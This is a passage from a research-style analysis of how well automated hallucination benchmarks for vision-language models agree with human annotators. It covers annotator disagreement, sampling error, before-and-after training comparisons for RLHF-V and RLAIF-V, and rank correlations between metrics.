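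People also disagree about inferences. M-HalDetect has an analysis class that keeps plausible interpretations out of the hallucination count. SHEEP has no such class, so an annotator must either accept an inference or mark it as a hallucination. Ehsan and colleagues found that annotators had marked some correct guesses about where a photograph was taken as hallucinations because nothing in the image explicitly identified the location. The Eiffel Tower example in the guidelines doesn't settle such cases, because someone who recognises a less famous landmark will accept an inference that another person considers unsupported.

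Hedged claims raise a similar problem, and the written rules for them differ between studies. In *Tone Matters* (2026), people gave one verdict per response to prompts about things that were absent from the image or illegible. A response counted as free of hallucination if it refused, said the information was missing, or expressed appropriate uncertainty. Under the SHEEP guidelines, annotators leave phrases such as "it might be" unmarked but judge the claim that follows. In the contest data printed by Vázquez and colleagues, one answer describes a smiley face on a protest banner as "potentially symbolizing positive values", and all three annotators marked "positive" despite the hedge. A model that learns to hedge its guesses could therefore score better under the *Tone Matters* rule without improving under the SHEEP rule.

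Annotators of the same banner answer noticed the same problem but recorded it differently. The model's description of the writing included the phrase "mathematical symbols such as a fraction and an equation with a negative sign". Two annotators marked the whole phrase and labelled it "other". The third marked only "a fraction and" and "with a negative sign", and labelled them as misread text. In the random sample, agreement on the type of error was only 0.43 on the standard version of Krippendorff's alpha, even among answers in which all three annotators found a hallucination. Because people can classify the same error differently, MHumanEval's separate rates for objects, positions and numbers may be less repeatable than its overall rate.

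Position words are a likely source of disagreement because many have no clear cut-off. The SHEEP guidelines, for example, have no rule for how close a person must be to a car to count as "near" it. SHEEP groups wrong positions with wrong colours and activities under mischaracterization, so it gives no separate agreement figure for positions.

Small details and severity matter most when people compare whole answers. Sun and colleagues gave their labelers worked examples, one of which compares two answers about a cat on a couch. The first loses because it says the cat's front paws are tucked under its chest, when they are in front of it. In another example, about a crowded street, the first answer mentions an Apple store and parked vehicles, and the second mentions a man with an umbrella. Sun and colleagues judge that the second has fewer hallucinations. They count the store as an error because,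 they say, the image shows "an Apple shop but no Apple store", a distinction that many careful people would not draw. A response-level rate avoids weighing errors against each other, but it counts the mistake about the cat's paws the same as an invented person.

Not all of the disagreement is random. Ehsan and colleagues ran five vision-language models over the test answers and counted how many of them flagged each character. On average, 0.11 of the three annotators had marked a character that no model flagged, compared with 2.07 for a character that all five flagged. People and models agree on which passages are clear-cut and which are doubtful. Part of this match must come from training, since Ehsan and colleagues had trained four of the models on the SHEEP annotators' own marks.

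### How uncertain is a hand-counted rate?

When annotators disagree, the rate depends on how the researchers combine their marks. *SKstars at SHROOM* reports that 74.7% of the English training answers contain at least one hallucinated span, which means a span that at least one annotator marked. The English presence score of 0.47 implies that 26.5% of annotator pairs disagree, and hence that the three annotators split on about 40% of answers. Subtracting this from 74.7% leaves about 35% of answers in which all three found a hallucination. So the response-level rate for the same answers is about 75% if one annotator is enough and about 35% if the verdict has to be unanimous, with a majority vote somewhere between. (The two inputs cover slightly different sets of English answers, so the 35% is approximate.)

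Differences in how people mark hallucinated spans affect a comparison between two models less if the same people judge both by the same rule, without knowing which model wrote what. Comparisons of rates from two papers lack these controls.

Then there is sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from reading only some of the answers a model could give. For a response-level rate p measured on n answers, the standard error is

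√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The model that Yu, Yao and colleagues trained had a hallucination rate of 55.5% on MHumanEval, or 81 of 146 answers. The standard error is √(0.555 × 0.445 ÷ 146) = 0.041, or about 4 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 64%. Halving the standard error would require four times as many answers, 584 per model.

The error on a difference between two models is larger. It would be about 5.8 points at rates like these if the two sets of answers were independent, so a gap would have to reach about 11 points to stand out clearly from chance. MHumanEval gives both models the same prompts, which usually reduces the error because a prompt that is hard for one model is often hard for the other. The size of the reduction can't be calculated from overall rates alone, because it depends on the individual verdicts.

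Yu, Yao and colleagues trained one version of their model with ordinary DPO and another with a variant that gives more weight to the corrected segments. The overall hallucination rates were 57.5% with ordinary DPO and 55.5% with the variant, and they present the lower figure as an advantage of the variant. The gap is three answers out of 146, which is too small to show that the variant is better. Even in the most favourable case, in which the two models' verdicts differed on only three prompts and the variant won all three, the result could easily be chance, since three coin tosses all land the same way one time in four. The results by type are also inconclusive, as the variant had fewer answers with wrong positions (11 against 17) but more with wrong numbers (21 against 17).

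The standard error accounts for careless slips by annotators, as long as the slips are independent, because they add to the variation between verdicts. It doesn't account for consistent bias. If one strict person judges all 146 answers, the measured hallucination rate shifts upward. Having that person judge more answers doesn't correct the shift, and only a second annotator would reveal it.

Word-level hallucination rates are less precise than the number of words suggests. A few dozen descriptions contain thousands of words, but the false ones cluster because a model that invents an object often goes on to describe it. Ehsan and colleagues report that the worst tenth of answers in SHEEP contained more than half of the hallucinated characters. Gunjal and colleagues evaluated their trained models by hand on 50 images. If the errors there were as unevenly spread, five descriptions would contain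 more than half of the false text, and a different sample of images could change the rate considerably.

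## Do human counts fall as much as automated scores after training?

Three preference-trained models have both an Object HalBench score and a human count from before and after training. In all three, the automated rate fell by at least three quarters and the human rate by about a third or less.

Yu, Yao and colleagues trained one of them, RLHF-V, from Muffin using human corrections. Yu, Zhang and colleagues trained the other two on AI feedback. RLAIF-V 7B starts from LLaVA 1.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training), and learns from a larger model's labels. RLAIF-V 12B starts from OmniLMM, which labelled its own answers. The table gives response-level rates, and the human rates cover all types of hallucination.

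| Trained model | Object HalBench | Fall | People (MHumanEval) | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF-V | 50.5% → 12.2% | 75.8% | 74.7% → 55.5% | 25.7% (computed) |
| RLAIF-V 7B | 54.5% → 10.5% | 80.7% | 67.1% → 44.5% | 33.7% |
| RLAIF-V 12B | 19.4% → 4.5% | 76.8% | 52.7% → 35.6% | 32.4% |

The abstract of the RLHF-V paper gives a different figure from human evaluation, a 34.8% reduction in the hallucination rate. That number covers only object errors, which fell from 33.6% of answers to 21.9%.

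The gap is too large to be due to chance. MHumanEval has only 146 answers per model, so the human falls are imprecise, but even the upper ends of their 95% confidence intervals are well short of the automated falls. The intervals run from about 12% to 38% for RLHF-V, 18% to 46% for RLAIF-V 7B and 12% to 48% for RLAIF-V 12B (computed here by treating the answers from before and after training as independent). The mention-level rates on Object HalBench fell by amounts similar to those automated falls (69%, 81% and 73%), so the choice of unit for the automated score matters little.

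Some of RLHF-V's improvement didn't come from preference training. Yu, Yao and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on VQAv2, a collection of short questions about images with human answers. They stopped cropping the training images too, because a crop can cut out an object that the text mentions. Fine-tuning on VQAv2 alone lowered the hallucination rate in human checks from 74.7% to 65.1%, half of the total drop (14 of 28 answers). It did not reduce object errors, which stood at 34.3% afterwards. There is no Object HalBench score for this intermediate version, so it is unclear how much of the drop in the automated score came from the same step.

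### Long descriptions and short questions

Object HalBench asks only for detailed descriptions, while 96 of MHumanEval's 146 prompts are MMHal-Bench questions, most of which need only a short answer. If training mainly improved the descriptions, the human-rated hallucination rate would fall less because a smaller share of MHumanEval's prompts ask for them.

The RLHF-V results allow a check. Yu, Yao and colleagues thought the text references in MMHal-Bench were too incomplete for GPT-4 to detect hallucinations reliably, so they had people judge the 96 answers and published that rate separately. Subtracting these answers from the 146 leaves the 50 descriptions, which come from Object HalBench. The counts below are computed by this subtraction and assume that both published rates use the same human verdicts. Every model in the paper gets a count between 0 and 50, which is consistent with that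 assumption.

| Model | Descriptions with a hallucination | Answers to questions with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 43 of 50 (86%) | 66 of 96 (68.8%) |
| RLHF-V | 31 of 50 (62%) | 50 of 96 (52.1%) |
| GPT-4V | 37 of 50 (74%) | 30 of 96 (31.3%) |

After training, people found hallucinations in 28% fewer of RLHF-V's descriptions and 24% fewer of its answers to questions. The automated rate fell 76% on Object HalBench, which also uses description prompts. The 28% is a rough estimate from 50 descriptions, but its interval of about 8% to 43% excludes the automated figure. The difference in prompts therefore explains little of the gap between the human and automated results for RLHF-V. The same check isn't possible for the RLAIF-V models, which have only one overall human rate each.

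### Several errors in one answer

As the teapot caption showed, an answer counts towards the response-level rate until training removes its last error. People mark every kind of error, so they find more errors per answer than a program that looks only for false COCO objects. The response-level rate from human checks should therefore fall more slowly, even if training removes the same share of every kind of error.

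The Poisson distribution gives a rough correction. It describes how many times something happens when each occurrence is independent of the others and the average is fixed. If the average number of errors per answer is m, the share of answers with at least one error is

p = 1 − e^(−m), which gives m = −ln(1 − p)

For Muffin, the human rate of 74.7% converts to −ln(0.253) = 1.37 errors per answer. The figures below are computed the same way from the other rates.

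| Trained model | Errors per answer, people | Fall | False COCO objects per answer, Object HalBench | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF-V | 1.37 → 0.81 | 41% | 0.70 → 0.13 | 81% |
| RLAIF-V 7B | 1.11 → 0.59 | 47% | 0.79 → 0.11 | 86% |
| RLAIF-V 12B | 0.75 → 0.44 | 41% | 0.22 → 0.05 | 79% |

Counting errors instead of flawed answers raises the improvement found by human checks from 26–34% to 41–47%, but the falls in automated scores are still close to twice as large. After training, people would still find more than half of the original errors, while Object HalBench would detect between a seventh and about a fifth.

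Real errors needn't follow a Poisson distribution, but two published results suggest that it is a fair approximation here. Yu, Yao and colleagues also applied their training to LLaVA, which reduced the share of hallucinated answers by 5.9% and the number of hallucinated segments by 13.8%. Given LLaVA's initial rate of 80.8%, the Poisson formula predicts that a 5.9% fall in hallucinated answers would come with a 13.5% fall in errors. It also predicts that 75% of RLHF-V's errors are in the worst 64% of its hallucinated answers, and the actual share of answers is 64.6%.

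There is no such check for Muffin. If its errors were bunched together, its true average would be higher than 1.37 and the fall larger than 41%. The corrections people made to Muffin's answers for the training set give some idea of how much higher, averaging 2.65 per answer on a different set of prompts. On the 50 descriptions, the Poisson estimates are 1.97 errors for Muffin and 0.97 for RLHF-V, a fall of 51%. Replacing the 1.97 with 2.65 raises the fall to 63%. To match the automated 81%, Muffin would have to average about 5.2 errors per description, roughly double what annotators corrected.

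### Object errors alone

Object HalBench covers only objects, so the human count for objects is a fairer comparison than the human total. For RLHF-V, the number of answers in which people found object errors fell from 49 to 32 out of 146. The Poisson estimate of object errors per answer fell from 0.41 to 0.25, or about 40%, half the automated fall. Other types of error therefore can't fully explain the gap between the human and automated results, and the human rates for position and number errors fell by more than the object rate.

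The object column isn't split into descriptions and questions, so people's object rates on the 50 descriptions could have matched Object HalBench exactly, at about 25 before training and 6 after. The questions would then account for the remaining 24 object errors before training and 26 after, a slight rise even though the number of questions with any error fell from 66 to 50. That is possible, since fine-tuning on VQAv2 didn't reduce object errors, but it seems unlikely. People also count hallucinated objects outside COCO's 80 categories, such as the teapot in the invented caption, and training may remove those more slowly.

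Before training, Object HalBench detected false objects in 50.5% of Muffin's descriptions, and people found them in 33.6% of its mixed answers. After training, the automated figure was 12.2%, lower than the human figure of 21.9%. The prompts differ, so neither comparison shows that the metric is wrong. But a reader with only the automated figures would think object errors were nearly solved, while people still found them in more than a fifth of RLHF-V's answers.

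### Automated scores that fell less than the human ones

Unlike object matching, some other metrics don't exaggerate the gain. Yu, Zhang and colleagues tested their models on MMHal-Bench, with text-only GPT-4 as the judge, and on AMBER's yes/no questions. The table shows the fall in the share of hallucinated answers for the first three measures and in the share of wrong yes/no answers for AMBER. The AMBER and MMHal-Bench percentages are computed.

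| Trained model | Object HalBench | People (MHumanEval) | GPT-4 judge (MMHal-Bench) | Yes/no errors (AMBER) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V 7B | 81% | 34% | 49% (63.5% → 32.3%) | 12% (26.5% → 23.2%) |
| RLAIF-V 12B | 77% | 32% | 12% (36.5% → 32.3%) | 11% (13.5% → 12.0%) |

AMBER showed a much smaller improvement from RLAIF-V training than people found, and Object HalBench showed a much larger one. GPT-4's grades showed a larger gain than the human checks for one model and a smaller gain for the other, though the human rate also covers 50 descriptions that GPT-4 didn't grade. On MMHal-Bench, the 12B model's result changed by four answers out of 96, while people found 25 fewer hallucinated answers out of 146. For these models, object matching on detailed descriptions overstated progress, but automated scores as a whole did not do so consistently.

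The Object HalBench rate can also stay flat while the human-rated hallucination rate still falls. Yu, Zhang and colleagues had each trained model write many answers to a prompt and kept the one to which it gave the highest probability relative to its untrained version. For the 12B model, picking from 16 answers left the Object HalBench rate at 4.5%, while the human rate fell from 35.6% to 29.5% (from 52 to 43 of 146 answers), a small change that could be partly chance. Still, an Object HalBench rate of 4.5% leaves little room for further improvement to show. For the 7B model, which started with higher rates, picking from 32 answers cut the automated rate from 10.5% to 6.8% and the human rate from 44.5% to 39.7%.

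An older experiment comes closer to a direct comparison, because people and a program both scored full outputs of the same kind. Gunjal and colleagues trained a detector on the M-HalDetect annotations to estimate whether each sentence of a description was false. They improved InstructBLIP in two ways. The first was a variant of DPO that uses no pairs of answers. It makes segments marked accurate more probable and segments marked inaccurate less probable. The second left the model unchanged, generated 16 or 64 descriptions, and kept the one that the detector scored best. They also tried the second method on LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl. People marked the results for 50 images.

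The detector's score is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a sentence is clean, so a fall in the raw score isn't comparable with a fall in a percentage. Converting the score with 1 − e^(−score) gives the detector's estimate of the typical probability that a sentence is false. The human column is the share of descriptive words in false passages.

| Model and method | Detector | Fall | People | Fall |
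|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP, DPO variant | 62% → 38% | 39% | 29% → 17% | 41% |
| InstructBLIP, best of 16 | 62% → 30% | 51% | 29% → 18% | 38% |
| InstructBLIP, best of 64 | 62% → 23% | 63% | 29% → 13% | 55% |
| LLaVA, best of 16 | 32% → 15% | 54% | 19.5% → 16.6% | 15% |
| mPLUG-Owl, best of 16 | 72% → 45% | 37% | 52.4% → 29.3% | 44% |

For the DPO variant, the human count and the automated score fall by nearly the same amount. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because the training and the detector were both based on the same annotators' marks. In three of the four rows where the detector chose the answers, its own score improved more than the human one, with the widest gap for LLaVA. This is expected because choosing by a score favours truthful descriptions and also false ones that the detector wrongly accepts. The sample is small and mPLUG-Owl goes the other way,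 so the pattern only suggests an effect of selection.

### Why GPT-4V comes out ahead with people

Object HalBench and the human count also rank RLHF-V and GPT-4V in opposite order. The automated response-level rate is 12.2% for RLHF-V and 13.6% for GPT-4V, but people found hallucinations in 55.5% of RLHF-V's answers and 45.9% of GPT-4V's.

The automated lead is only 1.4 points, and GPT-4V is slightly ahead on the mention-level rate, at 7.3% against 7.5%. The human difference is larger, at 14 answers out of 146, but still less than two standard errors if the two sets of answers are independent.

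GPT-4V's overall lead of 14 answers comes from the 96 short-answer questions, where people found 30 hallucinated answers from GPT-4V and 50 from RLHF-V. On the 50 descriptions, they found 37 from GPT-4V and 31 from RLHF-V. The human counts on descriptions therefore roughly match the ranking from Object HalBench, which doesn't test short answers. This case is weak evidence that object matching misjudges descriptions, and better evidence that a test of descriptions poorly predicts hallucination in question answering.

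Yu, Yao and colleagues instead attribute the reversal to how errors cluster. Human annotators found similar rates of object errors in GPT-4V and RLHF-V (22.6% and 21.9%), but a much lower rate for all error types together in GPT-4V, because several types of error tend to occur in the same GPT-4V answer. The worst 45.6% of GPT-4V's hallucinated answers contain 75% of its errors. If errors fell on answers independently, the worst 45.6% would contain about 67%.

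The clustering figures also allow a rough count of the errors. The remaining 54.4% of GPT-4V's 67 hallucinated answers, or 36.4 answers, contain 25% of its errors. Each has at least one error, so GPT-4V made at least 36.4 ÷ 0.25, or about 146, errors across its 146 answers. The same reasoning gives at least 115 for RLHF-V, and the true figure is probably near that minimum because the Poisson estimate is 118. GPT-4V therefore seems to have made more false statements than RLHF-V, although fewer of its answers contained any.

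Length accounts for much of this. Yu, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4V's responses name 2.1 times as many objects as RLHF-V's. If GPT-4V's error total were near the minimum, about a quarter higher than RLHF-V's, GPT-4V would make fewer errors per object named. Which model hallucinates less therefore depends on the measure. GPT-4V has a smaller share of flawed answers and, in that case, fewer errors per object, while RLHF-V makes fewer errors overall.

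A further experiment shows how strongly detail affects the response-level rate. The team fine-tuned their model on 1,200 image descriptions written by GPT-4V, and it then named 1.8 times as many objects. The human rate rose from 55.5% to 75.3%, about where Muffin had started. The same subtraction as before implies that people found a hallucination in all 50 of its descriptions, up from 31. The model had learned to write in as much detail as GPT-4V but could not perceive images as accurately.

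The later models don't show this reversal. RLAIF-V 12B hallucinates less than GPT-4V on both Object HalBench (4.5% against 13.6%) and the human check (35.6% against 45.9%). RLAIF-V 7B also does better than GPT-4V on Object HalBench, but the two are about level in the human check, with 65 hallucinated answers against 67.

### Newer models

It is unknown whether the gap persists in models from 2025 and 2026, because recent training studies have mostly used automated metrics without human checks. *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) and *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026) both train on preferences and evaluate hallucination on Object HalBench, AMBER and other automated benchmarks. *Beyond Seeing* (2026) uses POPE, CHAIR and AMBER, and acknowledges that it has no independent human audit of its preferences.

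Some researchers now use a stronger model to count errors. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trained a caption writer based on Qwen3-VL-32B with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several captions and learns to prefer those a judge scores higher. Gemini 3 Pro then counted false claims and missing facts for 160 images, checking each disputed claim against the image. People wrote the reference captions but didn't count the errors. When the judge gave one overall score per caption, training quickly reduced hallucinations, but the captions got shorter and left out more facts. The same Gemini model supplied the training scores and the final counts, so any kind of error it misses would be missed in both training and evaluation.

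Such judges may be good enough to replace people for some purposes. *SEAM* (2026) reports that a judge based on GPT-6.1 Sol matched human labels on 817 answers from GPT-5.2 with 97.4% precision and 97.8% recall. Those figures cover one model at one time, so they don't compare a model before and after training.

*CLOSE* (2026) reports the opposite of the RLHF-V pattern, though it tests a verifier that reduces object hallucination in captions rather than preference training. On 500 images, CHAIR counted 440 false objects from Qwen3-VL-8B without the verifier and 137 with it at the strictest reported setting, a fall of 69%. Two passes of blind checks against the images agreed that 58 of the 440 objects were absent, and none of the 137. Counting objects judged absent in at least one pass gives 99 and 2. CHAIR understated the improvement because most of the objects it counted were not false, and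 many of these false alarms remained with the verifier. The checks covered only objects that CHAIR had flagged, so they would miss invented objects outside its list and any wrong colour, count or position.

Human checks may also undercount hallucinations. *HalDec-Bench* (2026), a collection of human-labelled captions from recent models, describes their hallucinations as often subtle and easy to miss at first glance. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (Pang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training makes them harder to spot. The researchers trained LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, an 8-billion-parameter model, with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to questions about images. Its accuracy on their test rose from 60.7% to 77.3%, while its CHAIR rate for free descriptions hardly changed, from 29.6% to 28.8%. They then showed ten people 100 sentences containing a hallucination from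 each version, without saying which version had written them, and asked whether each sentence fitted its image. People caught 70% of the base model's false sentences and 60% of the trained model's.

The 10-point drop is suggestive, but it rests on 100 sentences per model and could be partly chance. The training also differed from RLHF-V's, since it rewarded correct answers instead of using pairs. If the people who judged Muffin and RLHF-V also caught 70% of errors before training and 60% after, the real averages would be 1.37 ÷ 0.7 = 1.96 and 0.81 ÷ 0.6 = 1.35 errors per answer. The fall would then be 31% instead of 41%, and the gap with the automated score would be wider.

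Training can also make false sentences easier for people to catch. Pang and colleagues trained a second version with a heavier penalty for mistakes on questions that people had found hard to check. People caught 77% of its false sentences, a higher share than for the base model, so a human count would slightly understate the improvement.

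## Do automated scores rank trained models as people do?

A metric that overstates every model's improvement can still help someone choose between training methods if it correctly ranks the models by how much they hallucinate. In the RLAIF-V paper, Yu, Zhang and colleagues report a human MHumanEval rate and several automated scores for each of 18 models, which allows a test of this. The 18 exclude two rows in which a trained model picked the best of many answers. Eight of the models learned from preferences supplied by people, by other models or by fixed rules. The other ten include ordinary open models, models with a modified way of generating text, and GPT-4V.

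Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings of the same models. It is 1 if the orderings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlations below are computed from the published rates and compare each automated score's ordering with the human one. The last column gives the lowest and highest correlations found by leaving out one of the eight models at a time.

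| Automated score | All 18 models | Eight preference-trained models | The eight, minus any one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, response-level | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.46 to 0.86 |
| MMHal-Bench, hallucination rate | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.56 to 0.96 |
| AMBER, yes/no accuracy | 0.42 | 0.07 | −0.39 to 0.29 |

Across all 18 models, object matching and the text-only judge both rank models much as people do, while the yes/no questions do so only weakly. All three correlations are lower among the eight preference-trained models. None is statistically significant at the 5% level, which requires a correlation of about 0.74 with so few models. One model, HA-DPO, accounts for much of the disagreement. Without it, the correlation rises to 0.86 for Object HalBench and 0.96 for MMHal-Bench.

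The human ranking is also uncertain. Converted from percentages to counts, the human results are 78 hallucinated answers out of 146 for HA-DPO, 79 for Silkie, 80 for AMP-MEG and 81 for RLHF-V. A few different human judgments would reorder these four models, yet their Object HalBench rates range from 12.2% to 39.9%. Treating the four as tied in the human ranking raises its correlation across all eight models to 0.82 with Object HalBench and 0.81 with MMHal-Bench. The correlation with AMBER stays near zero, at 0.01, so uncertainty in the middle of the human ranking doesn't explain AMBER's poor match with it.

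### Three models out of place

The table lists the eight models from best to worst by human count. All figures are percentages, and a higher AMBER figure is better.

| Model | People (MHumanEval) | Object HalBench | MMHal-Bench | AMBER accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V 12B | 35.6 | 4.5 | 32.3 | 88.0 |
| RLAIF-V 7B | 44.5 | 10.5 | 32.3 | 76.8 |
| HA-DPO | 53.4 | 39.9 | 60.4 | 75.2 |
| Silkie | 54.1 | 27.1 | 32.3 | 82.2 |
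| AMP-MEG | 54.8 | 31.7 | 36.5 | 79.5 |
| RLHF-V | 55.5 | 12.2 | 51.0 | 72.6 |
| POVID | 67.8 | 48.1 | 56.2 | 82.9 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 72.6 | 38.1 | 62.5 | 79.7 |

LLaVA-RLHF, which Sun and colleagues trained on human preferences, has the worst human count of all 18 models but comes tenth on Object HalBench. Its short answers to questions seem to be the main reason. Qwen-VL-Chat, which had no preference training, has nearly the same Object HalBench rate (40.4%), but people found flaws in far fewer of its responses (61.0%). They found flaws in 43 of LLaVA-RLHF's 50 descriptions and 63 of its 96 answers to questions, compared with 39 and 50 for Qwen-VL-Chat. So 13 of LLaVA-RLHF's 17 extra flawed responses were answers to questions, which Object HalBench doesn't cover.

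Yu, Yao and colleagues observed that LLaVA-RLHF tends to give long answers to questions that need only a few words. Asked when a photograph of a kitchen was taken, InstructBLIP replied in one sentence that it was daytime. LLaVA-RLHF wrote three paragraphs, citing bottles, cups, bowls and a potted plant as further evidence for daytime. Each added claim could be wrong. MMHal-Bench does include the questions, and it ranks LLaVA-RLHF second to last of the 18.

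HA-DPO is harder to explain. People ranked it fifth among the 18 models, tied with the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT. It ranks eleventh on Object HalBench and fifteenth on MMHal-Bench, where GPT-4 found hallucinations in 58 of its 96 answers. People found hallucinations in 78 of its answers overall. If 58 of those were on MMHal-Bench, matching GPT-4's count, the other 20 would be among the 50 descriptions, a rate of 40%. But Object HalBench flagged 39.9% of HA-DPO's descriptions for false COCO objects alone, so both automated rates could match the human count only if people found almost nothing else wrong with the descriptions. That would be unusual, since people found hallucinations in far more of RLHF-V's descriptions than Object HalBench did.

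So at least one of the three counts for HA-DPO is probably wrong. GPT-4 may have rejected answers that people accepted, the COCO labels may omit real objects, or the annotators may have been lenient. Each answer got only one human verdict, which isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

POVID has the second-highest accuracy of the eight models on AMBER's yes/no questions, 82.9% against GPT-4V's 83.4%, but people found hallucinations in 99 of its 146 answers and only 67 of GPT-4V's. AMBER also ranks some models lower than people do. RLHF-V has the lowest accuracy of the eight, and RLAIF-V 7B is twelfth of the 18 on AMBER but second in people's ranking. Correctly answering that an object is absent is evidently a different skill from leaving it out of a description.

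Yu, Zhang and colleagues also built their own benchmark, RefoMB. GPT-4 compares each answer with GPT-4V's, using a written description of the image that averages 706 words. Models' win rates on trustworthiness have a correlation of only about 0.5 with the human ranking of the 18 models (computed). RefoMB also has tasks such as creative writing, reading text and logical reasoning, which MHumanEval mostly lacks, so the two could rank models differently even if both graded accurately.

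### A comparison on descriptions alone

A newer study comes closer to holding the task fixed. Chen and Li (2026), in *Language Bias in LVLMs*, trained versions of LLaVA 1.5 7B to rely less on language bias, the tendency to predict an answer from the text while neglecting the image. The LBR version was trained with a penalty for this bias during instruction tuning, the stage in which a model learns to follow requests, and the LBP version with a similar penalty during preference training. Three annotators checked each version's detailed descriptions of 100 COCO images, a task close to Object HalBench's, and a majority vote decided the error count.

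| Version | Errors found by people | Object HalBench | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 155 | 54.7% | 114.5 |
| LBR | 121 | 52.2% | 118.3 |
| DPO | 137 | 11.0% or 15.8% | 116.8 |
| LBP | 83 | 12.3% | 117.4 |

Chen and Li give automated scores for DPO with and without an extra loss term. Object HalBench ranks both forms far ahead of LBR, but people ranked DPO behind LBR. The human gap is only 16 errors, about one standard error if errors occur independently, so DPO and LBR could be level. Even so, people found nothing like DPO's lead of more than 36 points on Object HalBench. Response lengths are similar, so verbosity doesn't explain the difference.

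DPO sharply reduced the number of invented objects, but errors in nearly all other categories increased. Object matching detects only the improvement. Chen and Li also suspect that models can lower their object-matching scores by repeatedly describing a few prominent objects. The result comes from one base model and one source of preference data, the RLHF-V corrections.

### What high validity scores mean

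*Measuring the Measurers* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the largest direct test of hallucination benchmarks against human judgment. Its method comes from psychometrics, the study of how well psychological tests work. Yan and colleagues ran six existing benchmarks on 20 model versions from nine families, including LLaVA 1.5, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL. For each benchmark, people judged a random sample of the models' answers for content that conflicted with the image. Yan and colleagues then calculated the Pearson correlation between the automated and human results, which is 1 when the two rise together in a straight line.

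They also reworded every prompt and correlated the automated results for the original and reworded prompts. They reworded yes/no questions by negating them, which flipped the right answer. Both correlations are in the table.

| Benchmark | What the model does | Correlation with people | Correlation after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | answers yes/no questions about objects | 0.96 | 0.36 |
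| AMBER, yes/no part | answers yes/no questions | 0.93 | 0.36 |
| AMBER, description part | describes an image | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| GAVIE | answers open questions, graded by a language model | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| MMHal-Bench | answers open questions, graded by a language model | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| OpenCHAIR | describes an image, checked without a fixed object list | 0.68 | 0.55 |

OpenCHAIR and MMHal-Bench agreed least with people. Yan and colleagues attribute OpenCHAIR's result to the fact that it checks only for false objects, while people also notice other errors. They think GPT-4o, which judged MMHal-Bench and GAVIE in this study, graded the degree of hallucination inconsistently. These correlations are based on only 20 models, some of them closely related. Even if the models are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for MMHal-Bench's correlation of 0.75 runs from about 0.46 to 0.90,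 so its ranking below GAVIE is weak evidence that it agrees less with people.

AMBER's yes/no part has a correlation of 0.93 with human judgments in *Measuring the Measurers*, far above its 0.42 in the RLAIF-V table, but the two human checks measure different things. Yan and colleagues had people judge answers to AMBER's own questions, and a person will nearly always agree with the answer key about whether "yes" is right. Some of the remaining disagreement comes from models that add a false explanation after a correct "yes" or "no". The human rates in the RLAIF-V table come from descriptions and open questions. A high correlation in *Measuring the Measurers* therefore means that a benchmark grades answers to its own questions well, but it is little evidence of how often a model will hallucinate when it writes freely.

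The RLAIF-V comparison also uses ranks and covers eight preference-trained models, none of which Yan and colleagues tested. They included some very weak models, and a few of these can raise a Pearson correlation by widening the range of scores.

The rewording results show that a ranking can easily change without any change in the models. On POPE, Qwen-VL-7B's accuracy dropped from 79.1% to 50.0% on negated questions, because it answered "yes" to only 2.1% of them. In description tests, scores changed with the length of the response. When Yan and colleagues replaced "Describe the image." with "Provide a description of the image.", one version of InstructBLIP went from an average of 81 words to 11, and its false-object rate on AMBER fell from 8.5% to 3.1%. Otter, another open model, wrote more under the new prompt, and its rate rose from 10.2% to 12.8%. The gap between the two models grew from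 1.7 to 9.7 points.

Yan and colleagues also built HQH, a benchmark of 4,000 open questions. Instead of giving a grade, GPT-4o decides whether the main answer matches a reference, then counts any extra false claims. HQH's scores had a correlation of 0.96 with human judgments, and its scores before and after rewording had a correlation of 0.99. Yan and colleagues designed HQH after seeing where other benchmarks failed, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

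### How well do people do at the same task?

Correlations with human ratings are hard to interpret without knowing how well one person's ratings match other people's. Matsuda, Wada and colleagues (2025), in *VELA*, measured this agreement for long captions. They collected 32,246 ratings from 1,020 people, who scored captions from ten models for detail, accuracy and fluency. The accuracy scale, which the paper calls relevance, covers wrong objects, attributes and relationships, so it is the closest of the three to a hallucination count. Each caption's reference score is the average of at least three ratings.

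Six other people then rated captions from two test sets, with three people rating each set. Matsuda and colleagues compared graders using Kendall's tau, which is the share of caption pairs that a grader puts in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, adjusted for ties. The table gives the results for relevance.

| Grader | First test set | Second test set |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with human captions | 0.02 | −0.10 |
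| GPT-4o, given the image and human captions | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o, given the image only | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| VELA | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| One person, on average | 0.47 | 0.53 |

If ties are ignored, a tau of 0.47 means that one person puts about 73% of pairs in the same order as the group. GPT-4o with only the image does so for about 68%. The text of the paper gives slightly lower human figures, 0.41 and 0.51. BLEU, an older metric, is close to guessing. GPT-4o did worse with the human captions than without them, so a reference text doesn't always help a judge that can see the image.

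VELA combines a small language model with an image-matching model, and it nearly reached the human level on the second test set. It had an advantage because it was trained on nearly 12,000 examples rated in the same way. A metric that reaches a tau of around 0.5 on single captions is about as good as one more human rater.

Ranking whole models is easier than ranking single captions in one respect, because a metric's random errors average out over many captions, though its consistent errors remain. Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CapArena*, showed graduate students two captions of the same image and asked which was better, collecting more than 6,000 votes on 14 models and on captions written by people. METEOR, an older metric that matches words and their synonyms, agreed fairly well with the votes on individual pairs, but it was consistently biased toward some models, so it ranked the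 models wrongly. POPE separated the models poorly.

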